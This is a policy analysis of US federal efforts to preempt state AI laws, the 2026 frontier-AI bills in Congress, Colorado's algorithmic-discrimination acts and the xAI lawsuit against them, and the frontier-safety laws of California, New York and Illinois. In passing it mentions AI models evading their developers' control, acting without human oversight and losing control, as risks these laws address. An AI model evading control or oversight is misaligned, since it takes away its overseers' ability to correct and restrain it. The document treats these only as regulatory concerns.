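None of this preempts a state law. The Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules that Congress has authorized override conflicting state laws. A president's policy does not, unless Congress or the Constitution has given him the power to impose it. Trump's instructions reflect this limit. He told officials to sue, attach conditions to money and draft a bill for Congress. A state can enforce its law until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

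The lawsuits face some difficulties. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. A state AI law therefore isn't invalid merely because companies elsewhere have to change what they do, though courts can still strike down laws that favor local businesses. The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws is also awkward for an administration that has been removing federal rules, since this leaves less federal law for state laws to conflict with.

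Conditions on federal grants may be more effective, because a state that needs the money might give up its law without a judge ruling against it. But agencies can attach only conditions that Congress has allowed, so states could challenge them too.

Trump's exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI limit only what his advisers could ask Congress to preempt. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one, so Wiley's complaint about "hollow carveouts" was largely justified.

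Civil-rights groups had particular reason to object, since Colorado's anti-discrimination law was the only state law Trump named. But the disclosure provisions also threatened rules that safety groups wanted, such as a state requirement that frontier developers publish how they manage severe risks.

The administration could also discourage a bill before it became law. A frontier AI bill by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the letter mattered. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, so his support for regulation evidently did not turn too many voters against him.

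### What Congress might accept in exchange

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework Trump had requested. The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to keep states from regulating how companies develop models. States could still enforce general laws, including those against fraud and harm to children. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, so safety groups would have lost their state laws on model development without gaining a federal agency.

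In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have set federal rules for frontier models and blocked state laws on model development for three years. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would largely have preserved state authority over how companies use AI and sell it to consumers. Safety groups therefore had more to lose from its preemption than civil-rights groups did.

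Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that the draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it was too weak to justify preempting the states, an objection that a stronger bill might meet.

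Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The bill narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks it addressed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases.

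Many safety specialists liked the bill too. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". AVERI, which works on AI auditing, still wanted to ensure that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, a company could go months without being subject to either.

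Civil-rights groups had little reason to make this trade. A week before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing, write disparate-impact liability into law and exclude preemption language. The FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption would have spared most state anti-discrimination rules, but its audits addressed the dangers of frontier models, and the screening programs that landlords and employers use are rarely frontier models.

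Senate negotiators considered a larger trade in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that their draft would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Two days later, ARI and its co-signers told senators not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

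### The bills of December 2026

By early December, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and his co-authors call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
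|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three bills mainly respond to AI safety groups, and the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which addresses the fear of losing control more directly than the 2023 order did. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay when models improve so quickly.

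It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Maloy, who represents Utah, said it leaves room for her state and others to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

A separate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, contains the civil-rights groups' demands. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced it in December 2025. It would prohibit algorithms that discriminate in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and credit, including algorithms with an unjustified disparate impact, and would require independent audits. This is close to what The Leadership Conference requested in July. The bill would also protect disparate-impact claims from an administration that reads existing statutes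 narrowly, though not from a Supreme Court ruling that such liability is unconstitutional. The three frontier bills at least partly meet one of the coalition's demands by letting states keep stronger laws.

Workers' demands fit neither kind of bill well, since an audit for discrimination does nothing about a punishing quota that applies to everyone.

Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. According to Hashim and his co-authors, Democrats will then control Congress, which should improve the prospects of bills that leave state laws alone. But Trump could veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

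## State laws on automated decisions since the revocation

Colorado was the first state to pass a law requiring private companies in many industries to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, eight months before the revocation. In May 2026, before the act had taken effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act drops the duties to prevent discrimination but keeps much of what people could have demanded under the old one after software contributed to a decision against them.

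Both acts apply to consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect someone's access to work, housing, credit, health care, education, insurance or public benefits. They distinguish the developer, which makes a system, from the deployer, which uses it (for example, an employer that buys hiring software).

### What Colorado first required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required AI developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This went much further than the 2023 order, which had only given private companies advice on the subject.

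A company could meet the duty without achieving equal results. If a deployer ran a risk program, assessed its systems each year and sent the required notices, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. In practice, the act mainly made companies look for discrimination and write down what they found. M-24-10, the White House budget office's 2024 memo, required something similar of federal agencies.

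### The two acts, duty by duty

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Risk program | Required, except for some companies with fewer than 50 employees | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
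| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, if possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the software's contribution, and the data and its sources | The software's role, within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
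| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Right to sue under the act | No | No |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removed all of the preventive duties, which are listed in the first four rows. Some coverage misses this, including Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, which describes the new act as requiring risk programs and impact assessments, though the act's text requires neither.

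The explanation companies must give people they turn down also became less useful. The 2024 act required a company to give its main reasons, but the new act requires it to describe the decision and the part software played in it, which may not reveal why the company turned the person down.

A company can now refuse a human review that would be commercially unreasonable, which is easier to show than technical impossibility. But if it does offer a review, the reviewer must have training and the power to reverse the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. The 2024 act set no such standard, so a quick glance at the score could have counted as a review.

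The new act exempts more of the health sector than the old one. Hospitals, doctors and health plans are exempt from most of its requirements except when they act as employers, though they must give patients a general notice that they use automated decision technology. Both acts largely leave the regulation of insurers' algorithms to a separate Colorado law.

Colorado's 2026 act gives some help to people who sue under existing discrimination law. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's anti-discrimination statutes, divides liability between them according to fault, and bars them from using the software as an excuse. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said called for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. Under the act, a software company can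 be liable for its customers' hiring, the question at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, if the customer used the product as the developer intended. But the act also disclaims any new private right to sue, so courts may have to decide how much these provisions add.

Observers disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the focus shifted from the technology to its real-world outcomes. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) emphasizes the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC's account fits the law's text better, because a company no longer has to study its system's outcomes across groups, and the new duties begin only when it uses software on a particular person.

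### One rejected applicant under each act

Suppose a Denver distribution company with 200 employees uses a vendor's program to rank applicants for a bookkeeping job and interviews the top ten. The program ranks one applicant 64th, partly because its data wrongly show a two-year gap in her employment.

Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to assess the program for discrimination risks beforehand. In a careful assessment, it might have asked whether marking people down for gaps hurts applicants with disabilities or women who had taken time off to raise children. It would have had to tell her before the decision that software would be a substantial factor. After rejecting her, it would have had to state its main reasons, which should have exposed the false gap. She could then have corrected the record and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

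Under the 2026 act, the company can post a notice on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must tell her what it decided and what role the program played. If she asks, it must name the program, its version and its developer, and list the types and sources of data the program used. She can then ask for her data, find the false gap and correct it. She can't demand that the company correct the ranking itself, but she can ask for a person to reconsider her application. A company that had rejected 5,000 people might reply that reviewing all their applications would be commercially unreasonable.

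She could not sue for a breach of either act, but she could sue for discrimination under older laws. The new notice would help by naming the program and its developer, which many people who joined Mobley's case did not know. She would still need to show a pattern across applicants, and under the new act the company may never have checked for one.

### Why Colorado replaced its act

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation, as businesses also argued. Four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it.

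Colorado officials struggled to agree on how to change the state's AI act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that in May 2025 Polis, Weiser, three of the state's members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027. In August, Weiser called the act "really problematic". A special session that month only moved its starting date from February to 30 June 2026.

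One difficulty was deciding who should be liable when software discriminates. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Polis released a draft in March 2026 that would make developers liable if customers used their product as designed, and customers liable otherwise. The final act divides responsibility similarly.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The speed suggests that the lawsuit added pressure, though the approaching June deadline did too. The lawsuit didn't start the process, because Polis's draft was already public. Rodriguez had said in March that its drafters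 were "attempting to keep the important parts of the policy", as Rocky Mountain Voice relayed from Axios Denver. The final bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### Did the revocation help or hurt the 2024 act?

The revocation gave the act's supporters a better argument, since the federal government was no longer encouraging similar safeguards. That may be part of why legislators refused to weaken the act in 2025. But they also couldn't agree on a replacement, which explains the same result whether or not the revocation influenced them.

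The change of administration hurt the act more clearly. Trump singled it out in his December 2025 order. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department's intervention four months later was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order. Polis was an unreliable defender of the act. EPIC points out that he had publicly supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have blocked the act.

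Trump could also have weakened the act indirectly. Colorado planned to judge a company's risk program partly against the latest version of NIST's AI risk framework, and the White House wanted to delete the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST had also removed material on bias, companies could have cited a weaker standard, although Colorado's attorney general could have designated another framework.

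Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had decided to revise the act while Biden's order was still in force, so it would be too strong to say that the revocation ended the act.

### The constitutional arguments

xAI's First Amendment claim starts from the premise that Grok's output is the company's speech. xAI argues that the 2024 act would force it to alter Grok to fit Colorado's views, "racial justice in particular", and to make disclosures about discrimination that it would not otherwise make.

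Colorado had not filed an answer by mid-November 2026, but the act and earlier court decisions suggest some replies. The duty of care covered decisions about people, such as an employer's use of Grok to screen job applicants, and left xAI free to have Grok discuss racial justice however the company liked. Rejecting an applicant is conduct that discrimination law has long regulated. In 2006 the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech.

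The act also disclaimed any obligation that would infringe free speech. This is a weaker reply, because such a clause may lead a judge to read a duty narrowly but can't make an unconstitutional duty valid.

xAI has a better argument about disclosure. Governments can usually require companies to state plain facts about their products, but a developer's account of the "reasonably foreseeable" ways its model might discriminate involves much more judgment. X Corp., another of Elon Musk's companies, persuaded a federal appeals court in 2024 that parts of a California law requiring reports on content moderation probably compelled speech unconstitutionally.

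The equal-protection claim has two parts. One concerns an exemption in the 2024 act for systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was promoting the kinds of discrimination it favored. On a narrow reading, the exemption covered inviting more people to apply, not choosing among them, and other civil-rights laws still applied. But it was probably the most vulnerable sentence in the act, because the act never defined "historical discrimination" and a company could expand a pool by showing job advertisements only to people of one race.

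The other part is the Justice Department's broader attack on disparate impact. In its complaint, excerpted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argues that companies would adjust their systems to eliminate every disparity, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department (2026)).

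Colorado can reply that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so a company that could justify its tool under ordinary discrimination law had nothing to correct. A cautious company might still adjust its results to avoid a legal dispute, but that concern also applies to existing disparate-impact law. If the concern is enough to defeat Colorado's act, much of that existing law is also at risk.

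xAI also claims that the act was too vague and that it regulated business outside Colorado, because it protected state residents wherever a company developed or used the system.

EPIC notes that much of this dispute may now be moot. The replacement act contains no duty of care, definition of algorithmic discrimination or diversity exemption. xAI could still challenge the notices and documentation that the act still requires, but these are mostly factual. It may also be able to keep Grok outside the act, which exempts a chatbot if it is not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. To qualify, xAI would have to stop presenting Grok as a tool for screening résumés, a use it describes in its complaint.

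In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its old act, the Trump administration still singled it out as an example in a proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### The lawsuit and the rules in December 2026

Weiser agreed in April to temporarily not enforce the act, and a magistrate judge made the agreement a court order on 27 April. According to the terms reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules. Weiser may not enforce the act or open an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

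The order bars action over any violation that occurs before the end of that period, so on its plain wording Colorado could not later punish a company for ignoring the act in, say, January 2027. It also covers companies other than xAI. If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, the last day the act allows, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the court has no deadline for deciding. Since only the attorney general can enforce the act, its new rights will probably be unenforceable for weeks or months. xAI could shorten this by dropping the case, or the parties could ask the court to change the order.

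Weiser published proposed rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. He does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. The rules matter because the act leaves important terms open, including when software "materially influences" a decision. Suppose a recruiter sees the software's score for an applicant but says she relied only on the résumé. If the rules presume that the score influenced her, the employer will have to produce evidence that it did not.

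Business groups asked for narrower rules and more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption should follow the statute more closely and that companies should have at least twelve months after publication to comply. Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions, a fair point, especially because term limits will force Weiser out of office in January. Posting a notice probably doesn't require another year, but training reviewers and tracing the source of a vendor's data could take time.

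EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked Weiser for stronger rules. Even strong rules may have little effect without staff to enforce them. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### How other states decide who is liable

Some other states wrote or considered new AI statutes, as Colorado did, while others applied their existing civil-rights laws to software. Applying existing laws has generally produced stricter liability, because those laws already covered unintended discrimination and let people sue.

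| Measure | Standard of liability | Date of effect | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, House Bill 2094 | Failure to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Vetoed; planned for July 2026 | No |
| Texas, House Bill 149 | Intent to discriminate | 1 January 2026 | No |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Discriminatory effect in employment | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| California, civil-rights regulations | Intent or disparate impact in employment | 1 October 2025 | Yes |
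| California, privacy regulations | Failure to give notice, access or a way out; no separate discrimination standard | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions | No |
| New Jersey, civil-rights rules | Disparate impact | 15 December 2025 | Yes |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Existing discrimination law, with no defense that software decided | 1 October 2026 | Yes, for discrimination |

Virginia came closest to copying Colorado. In February 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have put a duty of care on developers and deployers. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He argued that it would burden small companies in particular and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination. Defenders of the revocation also point to existing laws, but relying on those laws leaves the same gap in enforcement in both cases.

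Texas moved furthest from Colorado's approach. A December 2024 draft of its bill resembled Colorado's act and included a duty of care. The version that became law in June 2025 prohibits companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. If a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women and nobody intended the disparity, the employer has not broken this law, even if the tool is useless at predicting good work. Texans can still bring disparate-impact claims under older employment laws.

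Illinois House Bill 3773 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. Because the bill amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, workers can use that law's complaint process and eventually go to court. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the bill in August 2024, before the revocation, so the revocation cannot have caused it.

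One of California's two sets of rules comes from its Civil Rights Council, which clarified that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems and that a software vendor can count as an employer's agent. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The council did not require bias tests, but an employer that never ran them will have a harder time defending its software, because a court can consider whether the employer tested, how good the tests were and what it did about the results.

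The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote another set of rules, which require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for an important decision and let people ask how the technology worked. People can also opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human or meets another exception, such as one for some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

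California's privacy rules and Colorado's act begin on the same day but differ greatly in scope (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, generally those with large revenues or a lot of personal data, and only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter seriously considers each ranked application, the employer might fall outside California's privacy rules, but the same ranking could still bring it under Colorado's act.

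New Jersey is the clearest example of a state strengthening a protection as the federal government withdrew it, although it proposed the change in June 2024, when Biden was still president. Its Division on Civil Rights wrote detailed disparate-impact rules for employment, housing, lending and other fields, and expressly applied them to automated tools. The rules took effect in the same month that the US Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for programs receiving federal money.

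Connecticut tried for years to pass a duty of care, and its early bill served as a model for Colorado's. The act it passed in 2026 is more modest. According to Mills, since October employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to an automated system, and starting in October 2027 they must disclose more detail about their hiring tools.

### Which civil-rights demands carried

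States have adopted the demand for notice most widely. Colorado, Illinois and California require notice in some form, and Connecticut's fuller disclosure requirements take effect in 2027. Coloradans will have a right to notice from many private companies, while the federal government no longer expressly guarantees notice in its own decisions. States have adopted explanation and appeal less widely. Colorado kept weaker versions of both, and California's privacy rules offer access to information and, in many cases, an opt-out or a human appeal.

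It is doubtful that these demands succeeded because of the revocation. Colorado's notices and appeals come from its 2024 act, and the later rewrite kept them. Before the revocation, Illinois had enacted its law, and California's and New Jersey's civil-rights agencies had proposed their rules. After January 2025, civil-rights and consumer groups worked to keep or strengthen such protections, and the federal withdrawal gave them another reason to do so, but few new protections began then.

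States have largely abandoned duties to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Colorado repealed its duty of care, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's, and Texas and Connecticut dropped theirs before passing their laws. California is a partial exception because its privacy rules require risk assessments for important automated decisions, though these assessments concern privacy more than unequal results.

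These states have done little to make bias testing compulsory. None of the seven measures above requires annual bias audits, which New York City has required for some hiring software since 2023. California's civil-rights rules give employers a reason to test but do not require it.

New AI statutes have not given people a right to sue, and even Colorado's stronger 2024 act left enforcement to the attorney general. Illinois, New Jersey and California's employment rules are exceptions because they rely on civil-rights laws that individuals could already enforce. Applicants there can challenge a tool's unequal results in court without waiting for the state to act. Applicants in Colorado or Texas can also sue under older discrimination laws, but only the attorney general can enforce the requirements added by the new AI statutes.

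## State laws on frontier AI since the revocation

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

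These laws address the dangers that worried AI safety groups, but they do not help people rejected by a landlord's or employer's software. They require companies to publish some of the information that the 2023 order required them to report confidentially to the Commerce Department.

### What the three laws require

The state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

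| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final text in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
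| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel | No comparable scheme | Protections and confidential channels |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Wrongful rejections by a hiring tool would not meet this definition, even if they affected a million people.

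A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but the laws don't set a test that every model must pass. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will examine each new frontier model before release, it breaks California law by skipping that step. A competitor that made no such promise can release an equally capable model without the examination. The first developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

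Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. Large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part. New York requires the report "before or at the time" of deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's timing is the same, so a company can wait until release day to publish.

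The state learns somewhat earlier about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar summaries for its own emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries matter because the intrusions of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

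New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois both require a report within 24 hours. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would have no duty under that law to report the theft of a very dangerous model's weights until someone was hurt.

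New York's act was broader when first signed. The National Law Review lists theft of model weights, failure of safety controls and unauthorized use of a model among the act's reportable incidents. But Governor Kathy Hochul's final version started from California's text.

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report their company's conduct to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe it poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its response. They can sue if the company retaliates. An engineer who comes across the same danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

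Illinois has its own whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's act banned retaliation when it was first signed, according to the National Law Review, but the rewritten act appears to rely mostly on the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees.

### Illinois's audits and California's SB 813

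Illinois is the first state to require independent checks of large developers' compliance. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a wider move from companies' own reports toward independent verification.

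An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders usually can't tell from a published report. But a company can comply with its own framework and still release an unsafe model. If the framework allows the release of a model that gives some help with a biological weapon, an auditor could find that the company had followed all its rules. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. This is normal for financial audits too, and financial auditors have sometimes been unwilling to challenge their clients.

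In February 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which proposed voluntary outside certification of AI models. Under the original bill, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set safety standards and certify models against them. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by those models. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

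McNerney's approach could attract companies that an Illinois-style mandate would antagonize, because it offers them some protection in lawsuits. As a result, people harmed by a model might lose cases they could otherwise have won. The certifiers would also compete for developers' business, most easily by being lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a lax certifier, but only after detecting the problem.

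### From SB 1047 to three state laws

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, be able to shut a model down, and hire auditors. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

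Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, two weeks before the revocation. An early version included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after Newsom's experts recommended more transparency. The bill still did not include the "kill switch" or audits from earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

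The revocation can't explain why California wanted a frontier AI law, since its legislature had already passed one while Biden's order was in force, but it may have helped the second attempt. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and mentioned the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. He was objecting more to Congress's failure to pass legislation than to the end of the Commerce Department's collection of reports. In the act's findings, the legislature similarly justifies mandatory reporting by citing the inconsistency of developers' voluntary reports, not the end of a federal duty.

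The lobbying record is stronger evidence that the safety groups' arguments prevailed. The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* lists three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI safety, and Encode had helped organize opposition to the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Economic Security California Action campaigns mainly on household incomes and corporate power.

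None of the three is a union or a traditional civil-rights organization. Frontier bills had some labor support before the revocation, when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. But SB 53 has no provisions on discrimination, and its whistleblower rules are the closest it comes to a labor demand.

New York's act began closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a restriction that neither the 2023 order nor SB 53 contained.

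Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, City & State New York (2025) reported, and the final act does not include the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to the same article, California had changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers. Companies that had lobbied in Sacramento thus got much of the benefit of those changes in Albany too. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, and the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

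Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and complained that the federal government was lagging behind. Illinois lawmakers then built on both laws. LegiScan classes the Illinois bill's sponsors as broadly bipartisan, and the state's Senate Republicans publicized the law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). That remark doesn't connect the law to anything Trump had revoked.

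Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection plans for chatbots to build support among both parents' groups and safety groups.

### What the states kept from the federal duty

All three state laws borrow most clearly from the 2023 order in their definition of a frontier model, which uses a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the order's exact words. The wording reached them through SB 1047, so California's legislators had borrowed it long before the order was revoked.

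| | 2023 order | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| General models above 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Biological models above 10^23 operations | Covered | No separate threshold |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | No duty |
| Plans for future training | Reported to Commerce | No duty |
| Safety test results | Reported in confidence | Summaries published |
| Security of model weights | Reported in confidence | General practices published |
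| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Reported to the state |
| Independent audits | None | Illinois only |

The public now learns more about frontier AI than it did under Biden, but officials may get less advance notice of companies' plans. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required companies to tell federal officials about very large training runs months in advance, whereas a state may hear nothing until the company is using the finished model internally.

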